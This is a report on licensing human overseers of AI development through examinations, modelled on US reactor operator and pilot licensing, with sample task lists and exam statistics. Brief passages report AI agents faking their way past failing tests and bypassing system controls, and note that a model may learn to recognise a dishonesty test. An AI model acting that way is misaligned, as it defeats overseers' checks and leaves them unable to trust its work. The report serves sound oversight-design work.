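# Licensing AI overseers by examination: what reactor operator and airline pilot licences can teach

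## Operator licences and the job of overseeing AI development

An operator licence is the legal permission a person needs to run a particular kind of hazardous machine. The best-known examples are those held by nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots. Applicants in both trades take written, oral and simulator tests, and they must keep passing tests for as long as they hold the licence. No comparable licence appears to exist for the people who oversee AI development, even though AI now does much of that development itself. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code.

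### Two routes to a first day in charge

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses two grades of control-room staff: reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct them. The NRC's *PART 55—OPERATORS' LICENSES* sets out the federal rules for the medical examination, the application, the written examination, the operating test, and the licence and its conditions.

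An engineering graduate who joins a power station can aim straight for the senior licence. She usually works at the plant for a couple of years first, then enters a licence class lasting roughly eighteen months to two years, which mixes classroom teaching, simulator sessions and control-room shifts beside licensed staff. Early on she takes a multiple-choice examination in fundamentals, which covers reactor physics, thermodynamics and how pumps, valves and sensors behave in any plant. The licensing examination comes at the end and covers her own plant. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, she must pass a 100-question written examination and an operating test. In the operating test, examiners watch her direct a crew through faults on the simulator and have her walk through single tasks, explaining what she is doing. If all goes well, she takes charge of a control-room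 shift about four years after joining the plant.

A future airline captain in the United States takes many more examinations over a longer period. The first steps are the private pilot certificate, the instrument rating (permission to fly in cloud by instruments alone) and the commercial pilot certificate. For each, the student passes a written knowledge test and then a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions on the ground and then watches a flight. Aircraft with more than one engine require a further practical test. Full-time students get this far in a year or two. They then build up the 1,500 flying hours normally required for the airline transport pilot certificate, often by working as instructors, which requires more tests. The airline transport pilot certificate has its own course, knowledge test and practical test. Airlines usually combine the practical test with the test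 for a type rating, an addition to the licence that permits flying one type of aircraft, and hold both in a simulator. The new recruit next carries passengers with a supervising pilot and then serves as first officer, perhaps three or four years after the first lesson.

Becoming a captain takes longer still. US rules generally require 1,000 hours of airline flying first, and most airlines promote by seniority, so the wait can be two years or more than ten. When a place opens, the first officer takes a captain's course and another simulator check, then flies from the captain's seat with a supervising pilot alongside. An inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, watches from the cockpit on at least one of those flights before the new captain takes charge.

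Reactor operators and airline pilots qualify through experience as well as examinations. An engineer has spent years at one plant before directing a shift, and an airline captain has flown thousands of hours. So if reactors and airlines have good safety records, it is hard to say how much of that is due to the examinations, or how much similar examinations would help in another job.

The American reactor examinations owe much of their present form to the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve there stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator light showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They saw the water level rising in one vessel, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. A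 presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny judged the operators' training greatly deficient. It also found that their training simulator could not reproduce the combination of rising water level and falling pressure they saw that morning. In 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark, added questions on heat transfer and fluid flow, and brought simulators into the licensing examination. In 1982 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to set requirements for operator training, including simulators, and the NRC issued a revised Part 55 in March 1987. Before the accident many operators travelled to a simulator shared with other plants, but American plants now generally train and test their crews on a simulator that copies their own control room.

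### What a licence permits, and to whom

A certificate shows only that somebody passed a test or an audit, whereas a licence is legally required to do the work. The FAA calls a pilot's document a "certificate", but it is in substance a licence, because nobody may fly an airliner without one.

Aviation and nuclear power license people separately from organisations and equipment. An airline needs approval to carry passengers, the aircraft design needs its own approval, and each pilot needs a personal licence. A nuclear utility holds a licence for the plant, while the people in the control room hold their own. The same division would apply to AI. A company licence would permit a company to train powerful models, and a model licence would permit the release of one system. An overseer's licence would belong to a named person responsible for understanding part of the development work and for approving,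 correcting or stopping it. A company could hold the first two licences even if nobody on its staff could explain a recent training run.

The present system is closer to a certificate for companies than to a licence for individuals. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An audit against the standard checks whether management processes exist, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not assess what staff understand. When they looked, they found no published regime for the most advanced AI that makes continued development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building.

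### The development pipeline and its overseer

"Oversight" can mean anything from a signature to a full inspection, so it needs a definition. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. This definition excludes someone who understands a training run but cannot stop it, as well as someone who can stop it but does not know when to.

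In this report, the AI development pipeline is the series of steps that produces a model. Chan and colleagues divide research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The decision about release comes afterwards. No regulator appears to have defined the overseer's job, so the duties described below are illustrative. Suppose a team thinks a different mix of training text would make its next model better at mathematics.

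*Choosing what to try.* There isn't enough computing time to test every idea, so somebody has to rank them. AI can help here too. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases did so better than human experts. The overseer would need to know why an idea ranked first and what results the team expects if it is wrong.

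*Building the data and code.* The team or, more often, its AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) collect and filter the training text, generate some of it, and write the programs for training and testing. An overseer would check where the text came from and whether it included any of the mathematics test, which would raise the score without improving the model.

Small training experiments may need little more than a command, but a large run uses many machines at once, and the people watching it rely on rules of thumb and improvised fixes when something looks wrong. The overseer has to tell a harmless fluctuation from a fault and decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier saved version of the model or stop.

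*Analysing and evaluating.* The team now checks whether the new mixture helped and whether the model has developed dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviours. The overseer judges whether the comparison was fair and whether the tests could have caught such problems.

At release, someone approves the model for use inside or outside the company, or holds it back. That person may be unable to see a mistake made several steps earlier in the data or the scoring.

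An invented case in Bodkin and colleagues shows how one part of the definition can hold without the other. A team of five has plenty of control on paper but has lost track of what it is controlling. Its program trains many versions of a model, scores each and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70 per cent of the code, people reviewed every change, and the automatic checks all passed. The team's leader explains the design well until an auditor asks what happens to a run that breaks off early. The leader replies that the ranking leaves it out. In fact the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could beat finished ones, and the leader does not know whether that has already happened.

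Chan and colleagues call the shortfall between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation could narrow or widen it. Agents leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, nobody objects to monitoring them around the clock, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review. But agents also produce more code and experiments, their mistakes may be harder to spot, and researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice errors. The capacity to oversee consists of expertise and resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. An examination could measure only the expertise, and a company with both could still skip the review to save money.

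### How much of the work AI does

The three leading American developers have each published figures, and each measures something different.

Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures for the public to follow, one of which is the share of research and development that AI performs. Bodkin and colleagues report from the post that in August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The human's role here is very nearly the overseer's job, but, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, the definition does not require the human to understand the work.

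METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has provided some outside evidence on how this affects the pace of development. It examined Anthropic from the inside, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers cannot fully check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

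OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it achieves anything, so the ratio does not mean that AI does three quarters of the research. The agents' success rates are more informative, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November estimates of them. In October agents finished, without human intervention, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs to 25 per cent in writing the code that serves finished models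 to users. Monitoring a run is a form of oversight, so human overseers may increasingly be supervising agents that do oversight themselves.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. OpenAI's September figures fit that description. High-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

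Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and engineers approve it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview published in late November and reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu's statement is an executive's judgement rather than a measurement, and Pichai's figure for code does not measure the share of research that AI does.

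These numbers are not directly comparable, but people at all three companies spend more of their time approving work they did not do. Some say they no longer follow it closely. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues raise a serious doubt about borrowing examinations from the nuclear industry to test whether a named person understands a pipeline well enough to oversee it. Reactor operators learn an engineered system whose theory is well understood, whereas a model's behaviour emerges from training in ways that its makers cannot read off from the code. An examiner cannot fairly ask for an explanation that nobody has. But most of what went wrong in the broken training run was in ordinary program code, which a person could have read and explained. Bodkin and colleagues draw a similar line in their own proposal for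 audits in which a team explains its work without AI assistance. They expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code and the process, but excuse people from explaining the root causes of a model's behaviour.

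## Listing what an AI overseer must know and do

A fair examination for AI overseers has to be based on what the job involves. The usual way to establish this is a job analysis, a systematic list of the job's tasks and the knowledge and abilities each one requires. Without such a list, examiners tend to ask about what they happen to know or what is easy to mark.

The American licensing exams for civil engineers are a simple example. NCEES, the council that writes them, began revising them in 2019, according to the construction industry magazine ENR. Panels of engineers worked with a testing expert on a survey that asked people in the field how much each topic mattered to competent work. A second committee turned the answers into an outline, and NCEES staff wrote questions to fit it. NCEES generally repeats this process every five to seven years.

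### From a reactor task to a test question

The NRC requires nuclear plants to go further and follow a "systems approach to training". They must analyse the job, write learning objectives from that analysis, build the training around the objectives, test whether trainees have met them, and revise the training based on how people later perform at work. The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft guide published in July 2026, explains how the agency's staff should judge each step.

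The analysis starts with a list of tasks. Operators, their supervisors, technical experts and trainers all contribute, because the NRC doubts that one expert can describe a complex job alone. Each task needs one verb and one object, a clear beginning and end, and an observable result, and different people should be able to perform it consistently. "Withdraw control rods" qualifies as a task, unlike "keep the reactor safe". For each task, the analysts record the starting conditions, the critical steps, the standard for success, and the knowledge and skills required. The NRC warns that experts find it hard to notice what is missing from such a list, so it prefers analysts to include too much detail and cut it later.

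One NRC example is the task of responding when the flow controls of a heat removal system fail. The operator must know which signals feed the flow controller and how it works, and be able to run it by hand. Each of these becomes a learning objective with an action, a condition and a standard. For the manual skill, the condition is a shut-down plant, the action is to control the flow by hand, and the standard is to keep it within a set band according to the station's procedures. A written question can test whether the trainee can identify the controller's inputs from memory. Testing manual control requires a simulator, where an examiner can make the automatic control fail and watch what happens to the flow.

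An exam question should also require the same kind of thinking as the objective it tests. In the NRC's example of a mismatch, the objective is to describe a pump's interlocks, which automatically start, stop or block the pump under set conditions. In the question, a plant at full power loses its outside electricity supply and, ten minutes later, starts losing coolant. The trainee must say what the pump will be doing half an hour after that. A trainee could describe every interlock correctly and still get this wrong. The NRC would pair the question with a harder objective, such as analysing how the system responds to abnormal events. An exam for AI overseers would need many questions of the harder kind, because someone who can recite how a scoring program works may still not notice that it has gone wrong.

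Examiners at today's large American nuclear plants draw on two catalogues of knowledge and abilities, one for each main type of reactor. Tindell and Cushing prepared the current edition for pressurized water reactors, *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (2020), and a matching one for boiling water reactors. The pressurized water catalogue has sections on plant systems, emergencies and abnormal events, components, theory, and knowledge that applies throughout the plant. Entries are rated for importance from 1 to 5, with separate ratings for reactor operators and senior reactor operators where both need the item. Examiners sample from the entries and normally leave out those rated below 2.5.

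The catalogues are meant to support "content-valid licensing examinations", in the words of the NRC's 2007 edition. An examination has content validity if it covers what the job requires, but even a thorough one may not show who will do the job well.

Plants use a different set of ratings to decide what to teach. In the NRC's example, they score each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the consequences of getting it wrong, and frequency, which runs from less than once a year to more than once a week. A task such as reading a thermometer may need no formal lesson. But the NRC says that the list behind the licensing examination should include all the knowledge operators need for safe operation, even if the plant chose not to teach the task that requires it. If the list covered only what the plant teaches, the examination would not test necessary knowledge that the course left out.

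The draft guide is most relevant to AI where it deals with automation. In newer reactor designs, operators do less manual work and spend more time supervising automatic systems. The NRC says that assessment should then focus on whether operators understand how those systems are performing. Even when a system needs no manual operation, operators may still have tasks such as monitoring it or interpreting its output.

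Automation can also change who needs a licence. The NRC gives the example of a conventional control room with two licensed operators. In a more automated version, the first operator takes over the turbine controls, and the second handles only pumps and fans and needs no licence. An analysis of an AI team might similarly show that only the people who approve changes or stop runs need a licence.

### What the pilots' standards add

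The FAA's Airman Certification Standards are the pilots' equivalent of the reactor catalogues. Each document covers a certificate or rating and divides the flying into tasks. For each task, it lists what the pilot must know, which risks the pilot must be able to identify and manage, and what the pilot must be able to do, often within numerical limits.

In the steep turn, for example, a private pilot banks the aircraft to about 45 degrees and flies a full circle. The pilot must stay within 100 feet of the starting height, 10 knots of the starting speed and 5 degrees of the chosen bank, and must come out within 10 degrees of the original heading. The knowledge list includes accelerated stalls. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings must support 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight, and the stalling speed rises by the square root of that factor. At 45 degrees the load is about 1.41 times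 the weight, so the stalling speed is about 19 per cent higher. A written question based on this entry might be to work out the stalling speed in this turn for an aircraft that normally stalls at 50 knots. The answer is about 59 knots.

The risks listed for the same manoeuvre include hitting another aircraft and concentrating so hard on the controls that the pilot stops looking outside. An examiner could ask about these on the ground and then see in the air whether the pilot checks for traffic before turning. The FAA gives every item a code, and an applicant's written test report lists the codes for the questions missed. The examiner at the practical test must cover those subjects again.

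The reactor catalogues have no separate heading for risk management, and the FAA's version would suit AI overseers well. Pilots learn to treat a waiting passenger or a tight schedule as a hazard. An overseer who knows how to check a training run, and can do it, may still skip the check the evening before a release.

### A sample list for one overseer

The following list is an illustration, and no regulator or company uses it. It is for the person who approves changes to a training recipe (the data, settings and code used to train a model). It continues the earlier example of a team that wants to add more mathematical text.

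| Task | Knowledge needed | Error to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the change with the request | What each setting does; how to read the differences between two versions of code | An agent misunderstood the request, or altered something else along the way |
| Trace the new text to its source | Where the data came from; how the filters work; how to search for overlap with tests | The training text contains questions from the mathematics test |
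| Check the trial runs | How much results vary by chance; how much computing each run used | The new recipe won because it had more computing time, or was lucky |
| Recompute the ranking | How the scoring program treats missing, repeated and broken runs | A run that never finished has beaten runs that did |
| Interpret the safety evaluations | What each evaluation measures and what it could miss | Mathematics improved, but the model became more willing to help with something dangerous |
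| Set the conditions for stopping the full run | What normal fluctuations look like; where the saved versions are; who can stop the run | A fault continues for days because nobody agreed beforehand what would count as one |

Several of these errors reflect problems that Bodkin and colleagues collect from other research. AI agents have left work incomplete, faked their way past failing tests and bypassed system controls. People also leave necessary context out of their requests, then fail to notice that the agent has built the wrong thing.

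The fourth task shows how an entry could become a test item. The objective might be to recompute the ranking and identify any run that should not be in it, given the raw results and the scoring program but no help from an AI system. The examiner hands over results from five runs, four that finished with scores of 58, 60, 64 and 70, and one that broke off early. The program's ranking nevertheless shows the broken run in third place with a score of 62. The candidate has to discover that the program gave this run the median score of the four finished runs, the same faulty substitution as in the invented case from Bodkin and colleagues. A good candidate would remove the run from the ranking and ask whether earlier decisions had relied on the same program.

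A list like this needs to draw on regular reports of real mistakes. Under the federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, the content of reactor operating tests comes partly from an analysis of operators' duties and partly from other documents, including Licensee Event Reports, in which plants report things that have gone wrong. The people writing an examination for AI overseers would need similar reports from AI companies. If each company kept its failures private, its examiners would know only about that company's failures.

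The NRC's advice on automation suggests at least one more task. Overseers will often have an AI system review the code before they do, so they need to know what that system checks and what it tends to miss. Otherwise an overseer might take a clean report as a reason to approve a file that the reviewing system never opened.

The list covers judgement less well. Two competent people should get the same answer when they recompute a ranking, so that task meets the NRC's demand for consistent results. They might disagree about whether a small rise in a safety score matters, and they could easily disagree about whether the experiment was worth running. The list omits that last decision because there is no agreed standard for marking it. An examination based on this list would be better at catching careless approvals than at identifying people with good research judgement.

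Rating the importance of each entry would also be hard. Reactor specialists can draw on decades of operating experience, whereas the job of approving work done mostly by AI is only a few years old and still changing. When a new reactor design has no qualified operators yet, the NRC allows technical experts to stand in for them, but it advises plants not to rely on task lists from older designs. AI companies would probably need to do the same, using their own researchers as the experts and expecting to revise the list often.

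### Can anyone examine what nobody fully understands?

The NRC expects the job analysis for reactor operators to include reactor theory, thermodynamics and chemistry. The sample list has no equivalent subjects, which again raises doubt about whether people can be examined on models that nobody can fully explain.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that systems built with deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, "cannot be directly analyzed, specified, or audited against regulations". They still want regulators to follow the approach that worked for aviation and nuclear power. They recommend an expert agency, licensing regimes, disclosure of training data and the capacity to intervene quickly, alongside research into designs that people can prove safe.

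Examiners cannot write an answer key for some of the most important questions about AI oversight. If a relief valve sticks open on a reactor, physics determines what happens to the pressure, so an examiner can mark a candidate's answer right or wrong. But if a team doubles the share of mathematical text in a model's training data, often nobody can say how the model's other behaviour will change until they have trained it and looked.

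Bodkin and colleagues reply with three tiers of understanding. At the highest tier, they expect every audited team to know the design, code and process thoroughly. At the middle tier, they ask for "good familiarity" and appropriate diligence with the key findings and the analysis of results. At the lowest, people need only match the industry's prevailing understanding of the model's internals and the causes of its behaviour. They require only that someone on the team can answer each question, so a licence would have to specify how much of this one individual must know.

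The reply works for most of the sample list, since a person can check the data, the trial runs and the ranking from records and code. Existing licences also do not require complete theoretical knowledge. A pilot must know that the stalling speed rises in a turn, but need not calculate the airflow over the wing. After Three Mile Island, American plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, so that a crew could keep the core cooled without first working out what had broken.

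But somebody had to understand the physics well enough to choose the right symptoms. Engineers know which combinations of temperature and pressure mean that water is about to boil, but AI researchers have no signs that dependable. If a model does better on a test for dishonesty, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. An overseer could know the design, code and process perfectly and still approve a change that made the model worse in a way no evaluation detected. The three tiers make the examination fair to candidates by excluding questions nobody can answer, but they don't reduce that danger.

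Bodkin and colleagues also ask for less depth on the analysis of results than on the code, which is wrong for this job. People who cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design have to learn about it from experiments, so they depend on the results more than a reactor operator would. Someone who approves changes to a training recipe should probably have to show deep understanding of both the code and the results, including how far scores vary by chance, which harms the evaluations could miss, and what the results would have looked like if the change had done damage.

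Another weakness of the lowest tier is that the prevailing level of understanding can change. It should rise if researchers get better at explaining models, but it could fall if people across the industry leave the explaining to AI, and then an overseer could meet the standard while knowing less than before. A licensing body could guard against this by writing down the minimum knowledge and revising it deliberately. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature and need refinement through use.

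### The software engineers' licence

Software engineers had a similar argument in the late 1990s. The Texas board that licenses engineers asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the computing branch of IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, to help define a licensing exam for software. The two societies were already working together on professional standards. ACM set up an advisory panel in March 1999, and that May its council voted to oppose licensing, saying it was premature and would not be effective against problems of software quality and reliability. In June 2000 the council withdrew ACM from the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too closely associated with licensing.

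Some of ACM's reasons concerned the scheme on offer. ACM (2002) later explained that software engineers could be licensed only as Professional Engineers, under the general American licence for engineers, which tested candidates on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that the Texas scheme covered only consultants, not employees of companies that built safety-critical systems. A licence designed for AI overseers could avoid both faults.

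ACM's deeper reason, which is harder to dismiss, was its fear that the public would take a licence as a guarantee that nobody could give. The Texas board said it wanted to protect the public, but the advisory panel agreed that no test then available could assure that a person's programs would be safe. "We do not have building codes for programs," the *Communications* article says. A licensed AI overseer's signature might likewise reassure people about a model whose behaviour the overseer cannot explain. The licence would have to state plainly that it certifies the checks and not the model.

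The panel was not unanimous. Some members thought that states would license software engineers anyway, so ACM might as well help the states do it properly. Others hoped that starting the process would make the field mature faster. The council decided that the possible harm outweighed any possible good.

Other organisations went ahead with a licensing examination for software engineers. According to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, ten licensing boards supported the proposal, and NCEES planned to begin with a "professional activities and knowledge study", a form of job analysis. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the National Society of Professional Engineers developed the examination with two IEEE bodies and the Texas board.

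The examination was first held in 2013, and NCEES counted only 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings. Only 19 people registered for the one in April 2018. Under its rules, NCEES must review an examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. After such a review, the board decided in February 2018 to end the examination, and the last sitting took place in April 2019.

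NCEES gave the low numbers as its reason and did not criticise the questions, so the episode is poor evidence that software work cannot be examined. Most American software engineers could get and keep a job without the licence, and few had much to gain from months of study. An examination for AI overseers would probably attract as little interest if companies remained free to let anyone approve a training run.

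## Setting and marking the written examination

No examination could cover an operator's whole job. A written paper tests only a sample of it, so somebody has to choose the topics, write fair questions and set the pass mark.

The NRC gives reactor operator candidates 75 multiple-choice questions and requires 80 per cent, or 60 right answers. Senior candidates answer 75 questions at the operator's level and 25 on the senior job. They need 80 per cent overall and at least 70 per cent on the senior questions, or 18 of the 25. Without the second condition, someone who got every operator question right could pass with only five senior questions right.

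### Drawing the topics by lot

The plant that trained the candidates may also write their examination, subject to the NRC's approval, but it doesn't choose the topics. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, an NRC regional office draws them at random from the catalogue of knowledge and abilities. This prevents the plant's staff, who know what they taught and want good results, from choosing convenient topics.

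The operator's paper always has 26 questions on emergencies and abnormal events, 37 on plant systems, six on plant-wide matters such as radiation control, and six on theory. The office draws topics at random within these groups. At a boiling water reactor, for instance, one group of abnormal events has 20 entries but only six places on the paper, so the office can number 20 tokens and pull out six. A second draw picks the kind of knowledge to test for each event, and a third picks the exact statement in the catalogue. No system gets a second question until every system in its group has had one.

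If the writer cannot produce a decent question on the topic drawn, they must explain why, and the NRC's chief examiner draws another topic. The NRC does not accept the explanation that the course never covered the topic. An AI company that wrote the exam for its own overseers would need a similar rule, or the exam might end up with fewer questions on whichever part of the pipeline its staff understood least.

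### Writing questions and limiting reuse

Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The wrong answers should tempt someone who hasn't learned the material, and common misconceptions work best. In one of the NRC's examples, the candidate must say how long a plant's stored water can keep removing heat after the plant loses its cooling-water intake. If the options are 15 minutes, 8 hours, 48 hours and 3 months, the candidate can rule out two by common sense, but choosing between 8, 24, 48 and 72 hours requires knowing the answer. The question writer must also record why each wrong answer is wrong, which exposes many bad questions before any candidate sees them.

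The NRC sorts questions into three levels. The lowest tests recall, such as the pressure at which a pump starts. The middle level tests comprehension, such as how two systems affect each other, and the highest tests whether the candidate can predict an outcome or solve a problem. Between 50 and 60 per cent of the operator questions, and at least half of the senior operator questions, must come from the upper two levels. So up to 37 of the 75 operator questions can be pure recall. A candidate who got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average 46 or 47 correct answers, well short of a pass.

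Up to three quarters of the questions can come from earlier examinations or training tests. At least eight operator questions and two senior operator questions must be new and test more than recall. Writers fill the remaining places by substantially altering old questions, for example by changing the conditions so that a previously wrong answer becomes the right one. Changing a pump's number isn't enough. When asked, the NRC said that a question already in a question bank can't count as new, even if it has never appeared in an examination (Iskierka-Boggs, 2021, *Summary of January 21, 2021, Public Meeting with Industry Operator Licensing Representatives*).

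### Marking

The plant marks the papers first, and the NRC then marks them independently. Nobody rounds scores up, so 59 right answers out of 75 is recorded as 78.6 per cent, which is a fail. The chief examiner marks any paper scoring between 78 and 82 per cent again, which for an operator candidate means 59, 60 or 61 right answers.

Candidates and plants can challenge a question after the examination. If two answers are right, the NRC accepts both, unless they contradict each other. It deletes questions whose right answers contradict each other, and questions with no right answer or with three or more. It will not delete a question just because it tests something trivial, since the plant and the NRC both had the chance to object earlier. The markers also look at how the whole class did. If everyone missed a question, the cause was either poor wording or a poor course.

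### How much can a pass mark tell you?

Even with perfect marking, the result depends a good deal on luck, because 75 questions are a small sample. Suppose a candidate would correctly answer a fraction *p* of all possible questions, and each exam question is drawn independently. The chance of passing is then the sum of C(75, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁵⁻ᵏ for every k from 60 to 75, where C(75, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 75.

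A candidate at 75 per cent ought to fail but has about a 19 per cent chance of passing, and one at 85 per cent ought to pass but has about a 9 per cent chance of failing. Raising the pass mark makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, whereas a longer paper makes both less likely.

| Paper | 75 per cent candidate passes | 85 per cent candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 60 needed out of 75 | 19% | 9% |
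| 64 needed out of 75 | 2% | 45% |
| 120 needed out of 150 | 9% | 4% |

Guessing makes this worse. The 75 per cent in this calculation is the share of questions answered correctly, including lucky guesses. Someone who knows 75 per cent of the material and guesses blindly at the rest will get about 81 per cent right on average, and so will pass about two times in three.

A common method for setting the pass mark, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff, asks a panel of experts to imagine a candidate who is only just good enough for the job. For each question, they estimate the chance that this person would answer correctly. If the estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the pass mark is their sum, 2.4 out of 3, or 80 per cent. Harder questions would produce a lower pass mark.

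The NRC instead keeps the pass mark at 80 per cent and tells writers to adjust the questions until they expect scores to centre there, with expected scores on individual questions between about 70 and 90 per cent. It also warns that specialists tend to underestimate how hard questions in their own field are, so reviewers' estimates are probably better than the author's.

Either method needs people who know what a barely competent worker looks like. Reactor examiners can think of operators they have met, but AI companies have few established overseers to go by. They would do better to try the questions on staff who have caught real faults and on staff who missed them. Until they had done that, a borrowed pass mark of 80 per cent would mean very little.

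### The pilots' papers

Pilot examinations have the same sampling problem, and American and European regulators handle it differently. The American knowledge test for the airline transport pilot certificate in multi-engine aircraft has 125 questions, each with three possible answers. Candidates have four hours and need 70 per cent to pass. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires 13 separate papers in subjects such as meteorology, navigation, performance and air law, and candidates need 75 per cent in each. They have 18 months to pass them all and may attempt each paper up to four times.

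This doesn't make the European licence four or five times as demanding, because Americans have already passed knowledge tests for their earlier certificates, and nobody can compare 70 per cent with 75 per cent without knowing how hard the questions are. The more interesting difference is that American candidates, unlike European ones, can offset weak meteorology with strong navigation. The written reactor examination falls between the two, since it sets a separate minimum for the senior questions but not for any other subject.

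An overseer's licence should probably lean towards the European model for a few subjects. A candidate who can't interpret a safety evaluation shouldn't be able to compensate by knowing the training code thoroughly. The drawback is that the examination would have to be longer, because each subject needs enough questions for a reliable pass mark. Splitting a 75-question paper into five parts would leave 15 in each.

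### When candidates know the questions

The FAA used to publish the questions in its pilot tests, and commercial study guides printed them with the answers. In a 2004 study for NASA, *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests: Learning or Rote Memorization?*, Stephen Casner and colleagues found evidence that memorising was a real problem. A pilot who has memorised that the answer to a fuel question is 14 gallons may be unable to answer it when the wind in the question changes. The FAA now releases only sample questions, and EASA keeps its question bank confidential, though candidates still share what they remember.

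Reactor trainees had an even better opportunity to memorise questions. Until 2021 the NRC set the fundamentals examination that trainees take early in the course. The NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations* describes a paper of 50 questions, of which 40 came unchanged from a question bank, five were altered bank questions and five were new. According to the NRC's *General Information*, anyone could go to the agency's website and read every question ever used. The instructions on the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor Generic Fundamentals Examination* (2017) set the pass mark at 80 per cent, or 40 out of 50. A candidate who had memorised the entire bank could therefore pass on the 40 unchanged questions alone.

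Memorising a whole bank is hard work and would probably teach a candidate some physics, but many of the questions resemble one another. One question in the bank (NRC, 2020) is about delayed neutrons, the small share that emerge a little after an atom splits. The right answer is that they emerge with less energy than most of the other neutrons. The next question opens in nearly the same words and repeats two of the wrong answers.

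The current licensing paper is better protected, but not completely. If a 75-question paper used the full allowance of 56 old questions, a candidate who had memorised all of them would need only four of the other 19 to pass, and blind guessing would supply at least four about 74 per cent of the time. This is unlikely in practice because writers can draw on training tests and on other plants' examinations, which leaves a candidate with too many old questions to learn easily. A new AI licence would start with no such stock. If its writers reused questions at the same rate, candidates could learn most of the next paper by studying the first few.

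### What happened when the fundamentals examination ended

The separate examination ended because of money and scheduling. Tindell (2019) reports in *Summary of February 13, 2019, Public Meeting with Industry Operator Licensing Representatives* that the NRC had cut the sittings from four a year to two, and that plants had complained about the effect on training. One option was to move the fundamentals into the main written licensing examination. Industry representatives said they would support a change if, among other conditions, the industry's own guidelines still required teaching and testing in these subjects.

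The NRC held the last separate fundamentals examination in September 2021 and began using the combined paper the following March. The combined paper always contains six theory questions, and the random draw sometimes adds one or two about components. Fundamentals have no pass mark of their own, so a candidate could get all of these questions wrong and still score over 90 per cent.

The change drew a formal dissent from within the agency, under the NRC's "differing professional opinion" procedure. The NRC agreed to look harder for ill effects but did not restore the examination. According to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), managers told the licensing staff to track what applicants and working operators know about fundamentals. The staff also trained inspectors to recognise gaps in that knowledge and rewrote the inspection guidance.

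The review covered 56 examinations and 625 applicants between April 2022 and September 2023. On average, applicants got 87.5 per cent of the fundamentals questions right. About 72 per cent of applicants had taken the old examination before it ended. They averaged 88 per cent and the rest averaged 86 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.117).

The published figures are mildly reassuring. They are consistent with anything from no benefit to an advantage of about four points for those who took the old examination, so they rule out a sudden collapse in knowledge but not a small loss. Nobody assigned applicants to the two groups at random, and both groups had taken courses in the same subjects, so the comparison provides little evidence about what would happen if plants stopped teaching or testing fundamentals altogether.

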